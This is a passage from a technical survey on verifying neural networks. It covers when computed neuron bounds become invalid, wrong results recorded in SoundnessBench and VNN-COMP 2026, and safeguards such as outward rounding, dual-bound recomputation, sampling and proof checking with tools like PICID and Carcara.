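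Changing the weights, even just by storing them with fewer digits, can also make the bounds invalid. A program can prevent both mistakes by saving the input region and the weights with the bounds. If the old and new regions are both boxes, checking whether the new one lies inside the old one takes two comparisons per input.

Bounds derived from an output constraint hold only for possible counterexamples to one property. In the earlier example, the condition b ≥ −1 raised the lower bound of a1 from −2 to −0.5. If a program reuses that bound for a property without the condition, it removes 28% of the input square from the model, including the point x1 = −1, x2 = 0, and would miss any counterexample in the removed region.

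Bounds computed inside a branch also hold only under that branch's assumptions. To get a bound for the whole problem, a program has to cover every branch and keep the loosest result, as Shmuel and Katz do for their joint inequalities.

### Wrong results in benchmarks and competitions

It is difficult to measure how often verifiers are wrong, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the hard problems. If one verifier reports a proof and no other finds a counterexample, the reported result is accepted.

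*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The networks are trained to give wrong answers at chosen inputs and robust answers almost everywhere else. Many verifiers run a quick attack first, so the training also hides the planted inputs from attacks, and the verifier has to go on to its proof procedure. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

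VNN-COMP has included a version of this benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. Of the 60 problems in the 2026 version, at least one tool found a counterexample for 45, verifiers proved 14 safe, and one remained undecided.

The verifier NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this benchmark, all on problems with a known counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one, on the undecided problem. It found all 45 counterexamples, while the next best tool found 39, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark.

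A correct answer earned 10 points in 2026 and a wrong one cost 150. Ladner and colleagues recorded these totals for the regular track:

| Tool | Problems solved | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

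The other five tools had none. The last column counts both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Such cases probably make up most of Agate's total, since this early prototype never received credit for a counterexample. Most of the entries for NeuralSAT and nnenum, 86 and 54, came from one benchmark, safenlp. Ladner and colleagues do not give the causes.

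The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the allowed region, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct, one for the original problem and one for the slightly larger one. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers did not use that counterexample to penalise other tools. The check still depends on rounding in the program that runs the network, so a borderline case could get a different result on another system.

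### Round outwards

The first safeguard is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In interval arithmetic, a program can do this at each operation or add a margin at the end. For a sum of n products w_j·v_j, the rounding error is at most about

n · ε · Σ |w_j·v_j|,

where ε is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision and 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision. This limit holds for any order of addition, which matters on GPUs.

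With 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the margin is 0.006 in single precision, so a computed upper bound of −0.002 would not prove that a neuron is inactive. In double precision the margin is about 10^−11, and the same bound would be enough to prove it. The actual error is usually much smaller than the margin because many of the individual rounding errors cancel.

Linear bound propagation needs a larger margin because each substitution also rounds the coefficients. For the result to hold for the deployed network, the verifier also has to allow for that network's rounding. In a MIP, this means adding some slack to the equations as well as widening l and u.

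Another approach is to verify the network's program code, modelling its floating-point operations exactly. This is still difficult for general software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 tasks. PeSCo wrongly reported between 10 and 27 tasks as safe, depending on how it modelled the mathematics library.

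Outward rounding protects only against rounding errors. If a program reads a weight incorrectly or uses an old input region, it will compute the wrong bound and then round that bound outwards.

### Recompute the dual bound

A linear programming solver returns a multiplier for each constraint along with its solution. These multipliers give a valid bound even if they are slightly wrong, so a program can compute a bound from them instead of relying on the solver's reported maximum.

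For the upper bound of b, the exact multipliers are 1 for each of the upper lines h1 ≤ 0.5·a1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·a2 + 1. Suppose the solver returns 0.999 instead. Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1, we get

h1 + h2 ≤ 0.999(x1 + 2) + 0.001(h1 + h2).

The first term is at most 2.997. The second is the remainder left by the inexact multipliers, which interval arithmetic limits to 0.004 because h1 and h2 are each at most 2. The sum is therefore at most 3.001, which gives b ≤ 0.501 instead of 0.5. This bound is slightly loose, but it is guaranteed to be valid if the program rounds this last calculation outwards.

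If the only known limit on h1 and h2 were 1,000,000, the leftover term could be as large as 2,000. Here too, tight starting bounds make numerical errors less harmful.

This check catches rounding and tolerance errors in the solver, but it assumes the constraints are valid. If an earlier neuron's bound is invalid, the recomputed bound may be too. For MIP-OBBT, the program would have to repeat the calculation for every case that the search closed and check that the cases cover the whole problem.

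### Test the bounds on real inputs

A simple test is to run allowed inputs through the network and compare every pre-activation with its bounds. If a value falls clearly outside its interval, the bound is invalid. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, includes such a check to find errors in verifiers.

Sampling is good at finding large mistakes, such as a wrong sign, swapped layers or an outdated input region, but it often misses small ones. If a program returned −0.6 as the upper bound of b instead of −0.5, about one random input in 39 would reveal the error. If it returned −0.501, only about one in 4,000 would. An image has hundreds of input values or more, so random samples rarely come close to a neuron's maximum. It is better to also test inputs that push a neuron towards its bound, found for example by following gradients or by using the solver's own best solution.

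The test is of little use for bounds that depend on an output constraint, because only inputs that satisfy the constraint count. If the property is true, no such inputs exist.

### Compare the bounds with each other

Bounds from a tighter method should lie inside valid bounds from a looser one. For b, interval arithmetic gives [−2.5, 1.5] and LP-OBBT gives [−2.5, 0.5], so an upper bound of 0.8 from MIP-OBBT would point to an error. That bound would still be valid, but the same error might make another neuron's bound too tight. If two intervals for the same neuron do not overlap, at least one is invalid.

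The comparison is a valid check only where theory guarantees which bound is tighter. With a badly chosen slope, CROWN gives a lower bound of −4.5 for b, looser than interval arithmetic's −2.5, even when the computation is correct. The program must also compare the bounds before combining them. A rolling-horizon subproblem, for example, already contains the old bounds as constraints, so its results lie inside them automatically.

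When such a subproblem has no output constraint, every allowed input gives it a solution. If the solver reports that none exists, either an earlier bound is invalid or the solver has made a numerical error.

None of these comparisons can detect a bound that is slightly too tight. For example, an upper bound of −0.6 for b lies inside both of the looser intervals, and only an input for which b exceeds −0.6 would show that it is invalid.

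### Let another program check the proof

Users can check a counterexample by running the network, but most verifiers give no evidence for a claim of safety. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, point out that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code, so bugs are inevitable. A proof-producing verifier records its reasoning as a proof, which a much smaller program checks. Users then need to trust only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

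The proof is a tree of cases. In the running example, these could be the four combinations of active and inactive neurons that MIP-OBBT considers, each with a proof that b is at most −0.5. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and recalculates each bound. It can do this without information about how the verifier found the bounds.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) produces such proofs for ReLU networks by combining the verifier Marabou with a solver for Boolean logic. For each closed case, the proof lists multipliers for the network's equations, much like those in the recomputed dual bound. The weighted equations must sum to 0, but the neuron bounds imply that the sum is negative, so the case contains no counterexample. Each bound learned during the search has its own proof and applies only below the point in the tree where the verifier derived it.

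An independent program, Carcara, checks PICID's proofs with exact arithmetic, and more than 99% passed. PICID returned one wrong result, and the proof marked the steps that could have caused it. When the multipliers fail a first check, PICID leaves a visible gap in the proof for a more precise solver to fill.

The multipliers also show which of the splits were used to close a case. PICID turns those splits into a constraint for the rest of the search, similar to the cuts in BICCOS. Partly because of this, PICID was significantly faster than existing tools that produce comparable proofs.

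Proofs are often very large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove learned facts that the final argument does not need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. The minimisation added 7% to 20% to verification time, not counting the rest of proof production.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) saves work by first simplifying the network. Any fast verifier can search for a simplified version that has the property. A proof-producing verifier then proves the property for that version, and a second proof shows that the result carries over to the original network.

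The checker can contain bugs too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs and formally proved it correct. But the *PICID* paper notes that the only formally verified checker does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. Carcara handles larger proofs but is not formally verified, and NeuralSAT's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic.

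A correct proof covers only the problem the verifier encoded. PICID's proofs leave out Marabou's preprocessing and treat the network as an exact function, so they do not account for rounding in the deployed program. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs of safety, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

For a MIP with OBBT bounds, a complete proof would have to cover the coefficients as well as the main search. The networks in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark had an average of 756 neurons after the first hidden layer, which means about 1,500 bounds, each with its own search tree. Minimising the proof could remove the bounds that the main proof does not need.
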